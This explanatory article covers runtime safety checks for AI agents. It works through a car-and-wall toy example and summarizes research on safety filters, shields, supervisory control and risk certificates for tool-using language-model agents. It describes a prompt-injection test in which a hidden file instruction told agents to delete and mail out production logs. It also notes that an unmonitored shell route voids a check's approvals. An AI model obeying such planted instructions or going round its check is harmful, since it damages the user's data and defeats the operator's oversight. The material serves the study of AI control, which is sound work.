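# Checking an AI agent's actions one at a time when its later actions are unknown

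## What a check on one action leaves undecided

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as steering a car, placing orders, editing files or sending messages. Some agents run behind a safety check, a separate program that approves, refuses or replaces each action before it takes effect. Control engineers call such a program a safety filter and have long used it on robots and aircraft. Part of its appeal is that it can treat the agent as a black box, because the check depends only on what an action would do and not on why the agent chose it.

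An action can do no harm by itself and still leave no safe way to go on. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In their example of a car driving fast towards a traffic jam, accelerating causes no immediate collision but can put the car where braking will no longer stop it in time. They also give a conversational example, in which a child asks a chatbot for help with food, the chatbot recommends taking a bowl, and the child soon puts a metal bowl into the microwave. Anyone who builds a check on single actions therefore has to assume something about later actions, and that assumption determines which dangers the check misses and how many harmless actions it refuses.

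### The loop

At each step, the agent observes the current state of the world and proposes an action to take now. The check evaluates this proposal, and either the proposal or a replacement takes effect. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent proposes again. The continuation is everything the same agent does after the proposal, and nobody has seen it at the time of the check.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, divides the check into a monitor, which evaluates proposed commands, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones. The check also has to meet the control deadline, use up-to-date estimates of the state and have a feasible alternative ready. Bajcsy and Fisac treat that alternative as a separate component called the fallback policy, a rule that takes over as a last resort and is designed only to avoid failure, even if the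 task goes unfinished.

A check that blocks an action needs another to replace it, because refusing is itself an action whenever the situation keeps changing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that causes an accident by declining to steer a fast car near an obstacle. They built checks for language-model agents, which follow the same loop of choosing an action and changing the environment. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe such a model as a policy, meaning a rule that selects an action in each situation. Its tool calls, database writes and robot commands change the environment's state.

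### World model, specification, verifier

Checking a proposed action requires a prediction of its effects and a criterion for which effects are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof certificate, which others can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

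A proof of safety relative to a model may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple estimate of how much model errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

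The paper's appendix defines the world model, the specification and the verifier as functions with different inputs. The world model takes a state and a single action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modeller cannot attach odds to some things, especially human behaviour. The set can cover several ways a person might behave, and the verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for each of them. The specification and the verifier, however, take a world model together with a whole policy, which fixes how the agent acts after every possible history. So the world model can be run on one action, but the verifier cannot reach a verdict until someone supplies the rest of the agent's behaviour.

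### The whole controller, or only the action

One way to supply it is to put the agent inside the model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, shows what this looks like. In lightly simplified notation, the thesis gives this sample specification:

Probability over ω that, for some person v,
Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)
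is less than 10⁻⁴.

Here ω is one way of resolving everything unknown about the world, and S is a slot in the world model for a controller. The comparison uses the same ω twice, once with the AI controller in the slot and once with a controller that does nothing. The specification holds if there is less than a one in ten thousand chance that someone is harmed with the AI controller who would have been unharmed with the controller that does nothing.

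This formula leaves no later action open, since the controller in the slot produces all of them. But the modelling language has to express the controller, including its neural network, and someone has to prove a bound on the network and the world together. Dalrymple treats the first requirement as mostly a matter of data structures and file formats, because a neural network is mathematically just a continuous function. Proving the bound is harder. Ammann concedes in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. Ammann's alternative is to train certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The original plan also included training frontier models into networks that are easier to verify, but the programme has since moved the £18 million it had reserved for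 fine-tuning into tools for modelling and proof. Even a successful proof covers only one controller, so it no longer applies if the developer retrains the agent.

The other way is to give the model only the action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe the verifier as a procedure that checks "a policy or action", and then work with the action. Their guardrail takes a pair (s, a), the current state and the action under consideration, and estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm. Under a theory τ of how the world works, their example of that probability, leaving out the reward, is

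P(harm, given s and a) = Σ over s′ of P_τ(s′, given s and a) × P(harm, given s′).

This formula sums only over the possible next states s′, so it does not include the agent's second action. Bengio and colleagues' framework does not rule out looking further ahead, because it allows the harm probability to be any function of the theory, the state-action pair and the data.

An action-conditioned world model takes a state and an action and returns the possible next states, without modelling how the agent chooses. It therefore works for any agent, including one that is too large to analyse or whose weights are secret. Pandya and colleagues, for instance, put the same guardrail around three language-model agents of increasing size. But because the model does not predict the agent's choices, the designer of the check has to make an assumption about every action after the first.

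### A car and a wall

A small example shows what can go wrong when an agent's later actions are unknown. A car drives towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall, a whole number from 0 to 12, and its speed v, a whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 13 × 5 = 65 states. Each action changes the speed by −2, −1, 0 or +1. The speed stays between 0 and 4, so braking by 2 at speed 1 stops the car, and accelerating at speed 4 leaves the speed at 4. The distance then falls by the new speed. The car crashes if d drops below 0.

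A transition is a move from one state to the next through an action. The failure set contains the states that the specification forbids, which here are those with d below 0 and are not among the 65. A doomed state is not yet in the failure set, but no sequence of actions from it can avoid that set.

Now take two proposals to speed up by 1, both at speed 3.

- **From d = 9.** The speed rises to 4 and the distance falls to 5. Braking by 2 gives speed 2 and distance 3, and braking by 2 again stops the car there.
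- **From d = 5.** The speed rises to 4 and the distance falls to 1. The hardest braking still leaves speed 2, the distance falls to −1, and the car hits the wall.

At d = 1, v = 4, no crash has happened yet, but all four actions lead straight into the wall. A one-step check compares the next distance with 0. That distance is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the check accepts both. At the next turn in the second case, it correctly rejects all four actions, but too late to prevent the crash.

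Only three of the 65 states in this example are doomed: d = 0 and d = 1 at speed 4, and d = 0 at speed 3. Even under the hardest braking, the car travels 2 more units from speed 4 and 1 more unit from speed 3, while from lower speeds it stops before moving. In seven of the other 62 states, the one-step check accepts an action that leads to a doomed state. One of these is d = 5, v = 3, where any of the other three actions would have been fine.

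Pandya and colleagues saw the same thing in simulation, where language-model agents steered a vehicle past obstacles using a written description of the scene. They modelled one guardrail on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, and trained it to predict whether the next state would be a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, and a moving car cannot simply stop in an instant. The share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than without a guardrail. Handing control to a trained recovery policy instead of stopping brought no substantial improvement, even though one such policy reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way. Pandya and colleagues attributed this to the timing of the handover. The monitor had learned to recognise imminent failures rather than inevitable ones, so it handed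 over control when recovery was no longer possible.

Doomed states can also occur in tasks that don't involve physics. In the same paper, a shopping agent has to bring a cart under a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. In one run, success required removing five of the most expensive items. An agent running Llama-3.1-8B used removals on other items and went over budget at checkout. Each removal made the cart cheaper, so a check on its immediate effect would not have flagged it.

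### Four assumptions as formulas

T(s, a) is the set of next states that the world model allows after action a in state s, and F is the failure set. A continuation π is a rule that gives an action in every later state. Safe(s′, π) means that s′ is outside F and that, if the agent follows π, every course of events the model allows from s′ stays outside F forever. The check accepts a in s if every s′ in T(s, a) meets the check's condition. The table lists the one-step condition and four that extend further ahead, with the result of each for the two proposals to speed up.

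| Assumption about later actions | Condition on each next state s′ | At d = 9, v = 3 | At d = 5, v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one-step check) | s′ is outside F | accept | accept |
| All continuations | Safe(s′, π) for every π | refuse | refuse |
| One fixed continuation | Safe(s′, π_fixed) | accept, if π_fixed brakes by 2 | refuse |
| At least one continuation | Safe(s′, π) for some π | accept | refuse |
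| The predicted continuation | Safe(s′, π_predicted) | depends on the prediction | refuse |

All four of the longer conditions rule out the second proposal, because no continuation from a doomed state is safe and so no choice of π can pass. They give different results for the first. From d = 5, v = 4, the car could hold its speed, reach d = 1 and then crash, so a check that requires safety under all continuations refuses the proposal. A check that assumes a fixed rule of braking by 2 allows it. If the fixed rule is to brake by only 1 each time, the check refuses it, because the car would cover 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before stopping and has only 5. If the check relies on a prediction, the result depends on whether this agent is predicted to brake in time. A check's conservatism is the share of safe proposals it refuses, and it arises from proposals like the first one.

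"Every s′" is a demand on the world, and it is separate from "every π", which is a demand on the agent. Bajcsy and Fisac combine a strict demand on the world with a lenient one on the agent. Their maximal safe set contains the states from which *some* policy of the AI avoids failure against *every* human behaviour that the designers consider possible. Extending the same leniency to the people around the car would be reckless, since the check cannot control what they do.

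Approving an action because at least one safe continuation exists is justified only if the check can override the agent, since the agent may not follow that continuation. If the agent next proposes an action that fails the test, the check can substitute the first action of a safe continuation, and it can do so again at every later step. A check that can only log its objections gets no protection from this condition. A test based on the agent's predicted continuation can work without the power to override, provided that the prediction is right.

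### How the assumptions nest

Three of the conditions stand in a fixed order. Suppose a state passes under all continuations. The fixed continuation is one of them, so the state passes under that one too. Suppose instead that a state passes under the fixed continuation. Then at least one safe continuation exists, namely the fixed one. Hence

All ⊆ Fixed ⊆ At least one,

where each name stands for the set of states that meet the condition. The order carries over from states to actions, because every check in the table applies its condition to all the next states in T(s, a). The permission list, meaning the actions that a check will allow in each state, can therefore only grow from left to right.

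Neighbouring sets can be equal. The second and third sets are equal if the car's fixed rule is to brake by 2, because nothing stops the car sooner. With the gentler rule they differ, and the state d = 5, v = 4 is in only one of them.

The condition on the predicted continuation also falls between "all" and "at least one", by the same two steps, but it can be stricter or looser than the fixed condition, depending on the case. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three filters from robotics and identify a main source of conservatism. Such filters check whether a backup manoeuvre would succeed, so they may change a command even when the agent's own course would have stayed safe. In the car example, this happens when the fallback brakes by 1 and the agent was about to brake by 2. If the fallback instead brakes by 2 and the agent was going to hold its speed,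 the first proposal meets the fixed condition but fails the predicted one.

The order holds only if the conditions share a world model, a failure set and an unlimited horizon. Suppose a planner searches for any escape but must have the car at rest within one step. It rejects d = 5, v = 4, while a plain test of hard braking over two steps passes it, so the "at least one" check is now the stricter of the two. Different world models can have the same effect. If the braking test assumes perfect brakes and the planner allows for brakes that sometimes deliver 1 instead of 2, the planner can find no safe continuation from d = 5, v = 4, but the test still accepts hard braking. Practical checks often differ in both horizon and model, so we cannot tell from the order alone which of two working systems will refuse less.

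### When one step is enough

The one-step check agrees with the "at least one" condition if there are no doomed states, meaning that every state outside the failure set has some action whose possible next states are all outside it too. Some action will then always pass the check. Control theorists call a set of non-failure states with this property controlled invariant. Capping the car's speed at 2 would give its non-failure states this property, because one braking step would then stop the car before it moved.

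The experiment by Bengio and colleagues has this structure. Their agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a threshold counts as an explosion. Choosing one option does not change what the others will do later, and if the guardrail rejects all ten, the episode ends without harm. Except that small risks add up over many choices, the guardrail needs only the probability of harm at the next step. The same is true in any setting where the check can stop the agent and nothing else changes while the agent is stopped. The shopping agent does not meet this condition because it has a checkout deadline, and the car does not meet it while it is moving.

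Most of the engineering aims at one more case, in which someone works out the doomed states in advance and adds them to the failure set. A one-step check against the enlarged set then gives the same answers as the "at least one" condition. For the car, with three states added, the check rejects speeding up at d = 5 and still allows it at d = 9. Anyone can find those three states by hand. Nobody can write out the full list for an agent with a file system and a payment card, so the designer has to compute an approximation to it or fall back on a stricter assumption.

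## Requiring safety under every later action

A check can avoid predicting the agent's later actions by accepting a proposed action only if no sequence of actions the agent could take afterwards leads to a failure. Computer scientists call this treating the agent's choices as nondeterministic, which means considering a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues represents people this way. The approach also suits an agent, because nobody has reliable probabilities for the choices of a model whose weights are secret or whose owner may soon replace it.

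*The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) calls a set of states viable if at least one course of events from each state stays inside the set, and invariant if every course does. In the example of the car and the wall, these two conditions differ greatly.

### The car with an unrestricted driver

The worst driver speeds up at every step, because this gives both the highest speed and the longest distance. Even from the most favourable of the 65 states, at rest with d = 12, the car covers 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 units in five steps and has only 12, so no state passes over an unlimited horizon.

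Some states do pass if the check looks only three steps ahead:

| Speed now | Units covered in three steps | Distances that pass | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6 to 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 9 to 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 11 and 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 1 |

So 15 of the 65 states pass the three-step test. The number that pass is 51 for one step, 34 for two, 3 for four, and none for five. Only three states are doomed, so the three-step test rejects 47 states from which braking would have kept the car safe.

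### Short guarantees expire

A three-step guarantee can hold and still leave the car in a doomed state. For example, the state d = 6, v = 0 passes the test, but if the driver then speeds up three times, the car reaches d = 0 with speed 3 and hits the wall on the next step whatever the driver does. To renew the guarantee before it runs out, the check must repeat the test at every step and refuse any action that leads to a state where the test fails.

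Renewal works from 14 of the 15 states, because braking by 2 always leads to another state that passes. The resulting check keeps the car safe permanently, but never lets it come closer than 6 units to the wall. Renewal fails from d = 12, v = 4, because even the hardest braking leaves the car at d = 10 with speed 2, where three steps of acceleration would cover 11 units. The car could still stop safely by braking again at the next step, but the check cannot approve any action from d = 12, v = 4.

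*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, deals with this by keeping a certified safe controller ready to replace the uncertified one that normally drives the robot. Once every period Δ, a decision module computes all the states the robot could reach from its current state within 2Δ under any controller. If any of those states is outside the safe set, the module switches to the safe controller. The window is 2Δ because the next check may be a full Δ away, and the safe controller must run at least once before the robot leaves the safe set. The safe controller must also be able to keep the robot within that set indefinitely.

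For the car, the safe set could be the 62 states that are not doomed, with hard braking as the safe controller. If Δ is one step, the agent may take any action in 27 of them, and the safe controller brakes in the other 35. With a longer Δ, the agent would be free to act in fewer states. The proof by Desai and colleagues uses only which commands the uncertified controller can send and how often. They note that analysing its actual behaviour would be more precise, but would mean no longer treating the controller as a black box.

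### Counting on the check's own later refusals

The unrestricted test is so harsh because it includes later actions that the check would itself refuse. If the check will still be running at the next step, it can leave those actions out. Let D be a permission list and D(s) the actions it allows in state s. The condition on each next state s′ then changes from "Safe(s′, π) for every π" to

Safe(s′, π) for every π that always chooses from D.

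The check relies on its own later decisions to approve an action, but this isn't circular if the designer first fixes the list of permitted actions and then tests it. The list passes if the designer can find a set of states in which no state is a failure, every state has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state in the set. An agent that starts in the set and takes only permitted actions can then never leave it.

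People forget the requirement about empty lists more easily than the other two. The one-step check also defines a permission list, and at d = 1, v = 4 that list is empty. "Every permitted continuation is safe" is then true only because there are no permitted continuations, and the car still hits the wall.

Adding a speed cap of 2 to the one-step check gives a list that works, and all 39 states within the cap pass. A better list allows every action that avoids both a crash and the three doomed states, and 62 states pass with it. Speeding up at d = 9, v = 3, which the unrestricted test rejected, is now acceptable. That action leads to d = 5, v = 4, where the list allows both braking actions but not holding the speed or speeding up.

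An approval is sound only if someone enforces the list at every later step. Suppose the check approves speeding up at d = 9, and the agent's next command reaches the motor by another route. If that command holds the speed, the car ends up at d = 1, v = 4, which is doomed. The approval depended on the check being able to refuse that command. Similarly, if a software agent has a second way to reach its tools, such as a shell that the check does not monitor, neither its past approvals nor its future ones are reliable. The same is true if an operator loosens the list halfway through a task.

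### Supervisors that can only say no

Control theorists worked out this arrangement for factories and computer systems in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, described the controlled process as a generator of strings of events, with a supervisor that restricts which strings can occur. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, explain that the supervisor enables or disables events and the process determines which of the enabled ones happen, so the nondeterminism is limited to permitted actions.

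The supervisor cannot disable some events, such as a machine breaking down or a brake slipping. A set of event strings is controllable if no such event can lead out of it. Ramadge and Wonham reduced deciding whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set within what the rules allow. If the supervisor sees only some of the events, the specification must also be observable, as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) explains. Roughly, this means the supervisor must never need to make different decisions after two histories that it cannot tell apart.

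The same idea entered machine learning as shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed permission lists for agents that were still learning. Their shield depends on the specification and an abstract model of the environment, but not on the learning algorithm.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out the limits of controlling language-model agents by refusing their actions. A check before each tool call can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many actions, in a form the check can recognise. It can enforce a daily cap on transfers, but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot take back a payment that has gone out, and refusing the payment would also stop agents that were about to confirm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes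 the same point about a booking agent. Refusals can prevent a wrong booking but cannot produce the right one, so the errors that remain are omissions.

A strict list is less practical when actions have random outcomes. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state with even a tiny probability, which may be most actions. A designer who wants the agent to get anything done then has to accept some probability of harm, and compute it for the agent most likely to cause harm using only permitted actions.

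### A tool-using agent as a small finite system

Baheri and Wei did this computation for language-model agents in October 2026, in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Their certificate is an upper limit on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a task of T steps. It holds for every agent that keeps to the permission list.

A language model's state is its entire transcript, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few Boolean predicates, yes-or-no facts that an engineer picks for the application, such as whether the agent has permission to write or is inside a protected directory. Four predicates give 16 possible states. The actions are a fixed catalogue of types of tool call. Any argument that matters for safety, such as the path of a file to delete, must appear in either the action type or the predicates. One action,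 HALT, hands control to a human and ends the episode. It is available in every state, so the agent always has at least one available action.

The software can respond to a forbidden proposal by halting at once, or by blocking it and asking the agent again, with HALT after the fourth refusal in a row. Either way, the proof treats the agent and this rule together as one controller whose executed actions are all on the list. Ray points out that blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so recordings of an agent running without a gate may not show how the gate will perform. The proof avoids this difficulty because a worst case over all permitted controllers already includes every way an agent might react to a refusal.

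The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- Markov property: the next abstract state depends only on the current abstract state and the action, and the rest of the transcript adds no further information.
- Irreversibility: once the system has entered an unsafe state, it stays there.
- Safe stop: HALT leads to a safe resting state from every state that is not already unsafe.
- Controller independence: the effect of an action does not depend on which agent chose it.

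A moving car violates the safe-stop assumption, but an agent editing files will often satisfy it.

### Worst-case risk, computed backwards

Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more steps that any permitted controller can bring about from state s. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. For each further step,

V_k(s) = the largest value, over all a in D(s), of Σ over s′ of P(s′, given s and a) × V_{k−1}(s′).

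Unsafe states keep the value 1, and the resting state after HALT keeps the value 0. After T rounds, the value at the starting state is the worst-case risk of the whole task. If a crash is treated as a permanent unsafe state and the car may use all four actions, the value after three rounds is 0 in exactly the 15 states counted above, and after five rounds it is 1 everywhere.

The formula evaluates one action at a time, but the result also covers agents that remember everything and choose at random. However the agent chooses, its next action is on the list, and a random choice among listed actions cannot be riskier than the riskiest of them. Repeating this argument for each step shows that no permitted agent's risk can exceed V_T.

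### Learning the risks from logs

Nobody knows the exact probabilities P for a real set of tools. Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier episodes. An engineer lists the possible outcomes for each pair of state and action, and the logs show how often each outcome occurred.

Ordinary logs have a statistical trap in them. What happened earlier in an episode influences what the agent tries later, so the number of times a pair appears is itself tangled up with the outcomes. A standard error bound for a fixed sample size does not apply. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a quota of n observations for each pair before opening the logs, use exactly the first n and throw the rest away. They then consider every probability distribution over the listed outcomes whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

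β = √( (2 / n) × ln( (2^m − 2) × R / δ ) ).

Here m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted probability that the true distribution falls outside its set for at least one pair. With three outcomes, 200 pairs, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 observations, β is about 0.14.

The recursion now also uses the worst distribution in each set. It finds this distribution by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the least risky outcomes to the most risky. Suppose an action leads to a state with no risk in 90 per cent of cases, to a state with a risk of 0.1 in 8 per cent, and to harm in 2 per cent. The plain estimate of its risk is 0.028. Moving 0.071 of the probability from the first outcome to the last raises the estimate to 0.099.

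If a pair falls short of its quota, its set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes. An action that the logs barely cover therefore counts as certain to have its worst listed outcome. With too little data, the certificate is looser but still correct.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the resulting bound holds for all permitted controllers at once. The confidence sets do not depend on the permission list, so the bound also holds for all lists at once, and the designer may choose one after looking at the data. Baheri and Wei do not claim that covering all controllers is new, since shields do so by construction. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the nearest earlier work they name, presents a shield that admits every safe policy of an uncertain model and no others. That shield must keep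 track of how much risk remains, whereas Baheri and Wei's list depends only on the current state. It also relies on samples from a simulator, while Baheri and Wei use passively collected logs.

### Choosing what to forbid

A list that permits only HALT is always certified as having zero risk, but it is useless. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting every action and computes the worst-case risk. If the risk exceeds the limit ε, the algorithm forbids one action in one state and computes the risk again, repeating this until the certified risk is within the limit. Because HALT stays available, forbidding more actions cannot raise the risk.

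Choosing removals by their number alone gives poor lists, because the way to make the start safe with the fewest removals is to block the agent from leaving it. The algorithm therefore weighs each reduction in risk against how often a reference agent pursuing the task would use the action. It also prefers removals that leave the goal reachable. In the first experiment, the algorithm blocked off the hazard and left the agent a route past it. The method is greedy, so it may miss a list that forbids less. Finding the best possible list is a separate computation.

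### A grid where the answer is known

The first experiment uses a 7 × 7 grid with an unsafe 3 × 3 block in the middle and the start and goal in opposite corners. Moves slip with probability 0.16, and an episode lasts 16 steps. Without a shield, the worst controller reaches the block almost surely.

From 12,000 logged episodes and a limit of 0.10, the algorithm built a list with a certified risk of 0.072. Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, so they could compute the exact worst-case risk, which was 0.009. An adversary playing the worst permitted strategy reached the block in 1.0 per cent of 40,000 episodes, while a competent controller and a random one both had a rate of 0.000. The certified risk was therefore a valid upper bound, but it was eight times the exact risk. It fell to 0.023 when they recomputed it for the same list with 120,000 episodes.

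Discarding surplus observations nearly doubled the share of state-action pairs that the list forbade outside the terminal states, from 25.5 per cent if it could have used all the samples to 50.5 per cent. The competent agent still reached the goal without proposing a forbidden move, so the share of forbidden pairs does not measure how often an agent's moves would be refused.

A certificate with 95 per cent confidence should hold for at least 95 per cent of randomly drawn datasets, so the second experiment repeated the procedure on 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the limit every time. It averaged 0.002 with 2,500 episodes and 0.008 with 12,000, because the tighter estimates from more data let the algorithm forbid less.

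### Five lists from the same logs

The next setting, a simulated file system, is closer to real agent work. The agent has to make an authorised change in a production directory and must get confirmation before it writes. Its tools are read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. One route to harm is to use chmod on the production directory before confirmation and then write or delete. Another is to delete files elsewhere and then use send. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent and contained no examples of either route.

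Baheri and Wei compared five ways of building a permission list from these logs, averaged over 200 runs:

| Method | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate with 95% intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Treat observed frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Certify only the agent that made the logs | 0.00, for that agent | 1.00 | 0.0% |
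| Worst case over the confidence sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

A competent agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes under all five, so ordinary use would not have revealed the difference. Treating the frequencies as exact gives unseen hazards a probability of zero, so the resulting certificate of zero risk was false. The policy-specific certificate was correct for the scripted agent, which never did anything dangerous, but it forbade nothing, and a different agent operating under it caused harm in every run.

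The worst-case method forbade only about four of the 96 pairs, although it too had no observations of the hazards. It could forbid so few because the engineer's lists of possible outcomes included the hazards. The logs showed which actions were well understood, and the lists showed which of the others could lead to harm.

### Replacing the agent

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the list built from the scripted agent's logs, without refitting it. The controllers were the scripted agent and three small open-weights Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each model run at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

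Without the list, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafe, so at 95 per cent confidence each controller's unsafe rate is below 2 per cent and the average across controllers is below 0.29 per cent.

At the less random setting, the 7-billion-parameter model was unsafe only when attacked, but the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of 39 cases. Its behaviour in clean episodes would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour under attack. The list stopped all 31 attacks by blocking the delete calls, and the model's task success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter model's task success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent at the same setting. It tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, but after a refusal it went back and asked. Halting at the first refusal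 would have prevented this gain. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began with the forbidden chmod every time, never finished the task and always ended in a safe halt.

The guarantee does not depend on how clever the agent is, and it covers a hijacked agent, which counts as another permitted controller. The experiment is a weaker test of the engineer's lists, because its models are far less capable than the strongest agents of late 2026, which would be better at finding an effect that nobody had written down.

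### Where the certificate fails

The owner can install a new model without computing a new certificate, provided the environment, the tools, the permissions, the predicates and the definition of harm stay the same. If an assumption fails, the number on the certificate does not change, so the owner cannot tell from it that anything is wrong.

A missing predicate breaks the Markov property. If the state does not record whether the agent has confirmation, the check cannot distinguish a harmless permission change from a dangerous one. Baheri and Wei detect such gaps with a statistical test of whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. They found no dependence in any of the 160 testable pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deliberately deleted the confirmation predicate, 4 of 7 pairs failed the test. Because the test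 covers only pairs that appear in the logs and only dependence on the previous state, it can show that a set of predicates is inadequate, but passing it does not prove that the set is adequate.

A designer can instead declare a tolerance η for how much the history may still matter, which can raise the certified risk by as much as Tη/2. In the file system, with ten steps and a limit of 0.05, a tolerance of one percentage point could use up the entire limit.

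A predicate can also be present but evaluated incorrectly. Software can easily check whether the agent is in a protected directory. But Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, where only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information. The certificate does not account for the judge's mistakes.

Leaving an outcome off the engineer's list is worse than lacking data, because even the widest confidence set contains only distributions over the listed outcomes. The recursion therefore gives an unlisted outcome a probability of zero. If nobody noted that a delete command can follow a link into the production directory, more logs from other commands will not correct the omission. Listing too many outcomes only loosens the certificate, so the engineer should include any outcome that they are unsure is possible.

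Controller independence fails when other people or programs respond to who is acting. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate a safety record from the early years. A purchasing agent could have the same problem if sellers recognise the new model and change their terms, because the old model's logs would record only the earlier terms.

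## Assuming a fixed fallback takes over

A check that can override the agent needs only one known rule, the fallback policy, that would bring the system to safety from wherever the proposed action leads. It does not have to consider everything the agent might do next. For the car, the rule could be to brake until it stops. The check then approves a proposed action if braking afterwards would still stop the car safely, and otherwise brakes now.

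### The test

The fallback has to end somewhere safe. The terminal set is a small set of states that contains no failure and that the fallback never leaves, such as the states in which the car stands still. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback reaches the terminal set without a failure on the way. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the check does the following:

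1. It computes the next state s′ with the world model.
2. It simulates the fallback from s′ for N steps.
3. If the simulated run avoids failure and ends in the terminal set, it lets a through.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback's action for s.

If the model allows several next states, the run has to succeed from each. The check tests one state at a time, so it doesn't need a complete list of recoverable states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) favours this approach for complex systems, where computing the full set in advance may be impossible but simulating one manoeuvre is usually feasible. Predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres, which is a reason to prefer a fallback that comes to rest quickly.

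The car can have a gentle fallback, which brakes by 1 at each step, or a hard one, which brakes by 2:

| Speed now | Units to stop, braking by 1 | Recoverable states | Units to stop, braking by 2 | Recoverable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| All | | 55 | | 62 |

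Hard braking recovers from every state that is not doomed. Speeding up from d = 9, v = 3 passes the check with the hard fallback but not with the gentle one. With the gentle fallback, the car brakes by 1 instead and moves to d = 7, v = 2.

The agent can make 62 × 4 = 248 proposals in the 62 states that are not doomed. Of these, 218 are safe, meaning they lead to another of the 62 states. The hard-braking check accepts all 218. The gentle-braking check refuses 22 of them, so its conservatism is about 10 per cent, and 18 of the 22 refusals happen at speeds 3 and 4.

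### Why safety lasts

The proof that this check keeps the system safe uses induction to show that the system is in the recoverable set at every step.

Suppose the system is now in a recoverable state. If the check accepts the agent's proposed action, the simulation has already shown that the next state is recoverable. If the check refuses, the fallback moves the system one step along an N-step run that avoids failure and ends in the terminal set. That leaves N − 1 steps, and the fallback can add one more at the end without leaving the terminal set, so the new state is also recoverable. Since no recoverable state is a failure, the system stays safe whatever the agent proposes.

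This argument holds only if the car starts in a safe state. Suppose someone switches on the gentle-braking check when the car is already at d = 5, v = 4, and the agent keeps proposing to hold the car's speed. The check rejects every proposal and applies gentle braking instead, but the car hits the wall.

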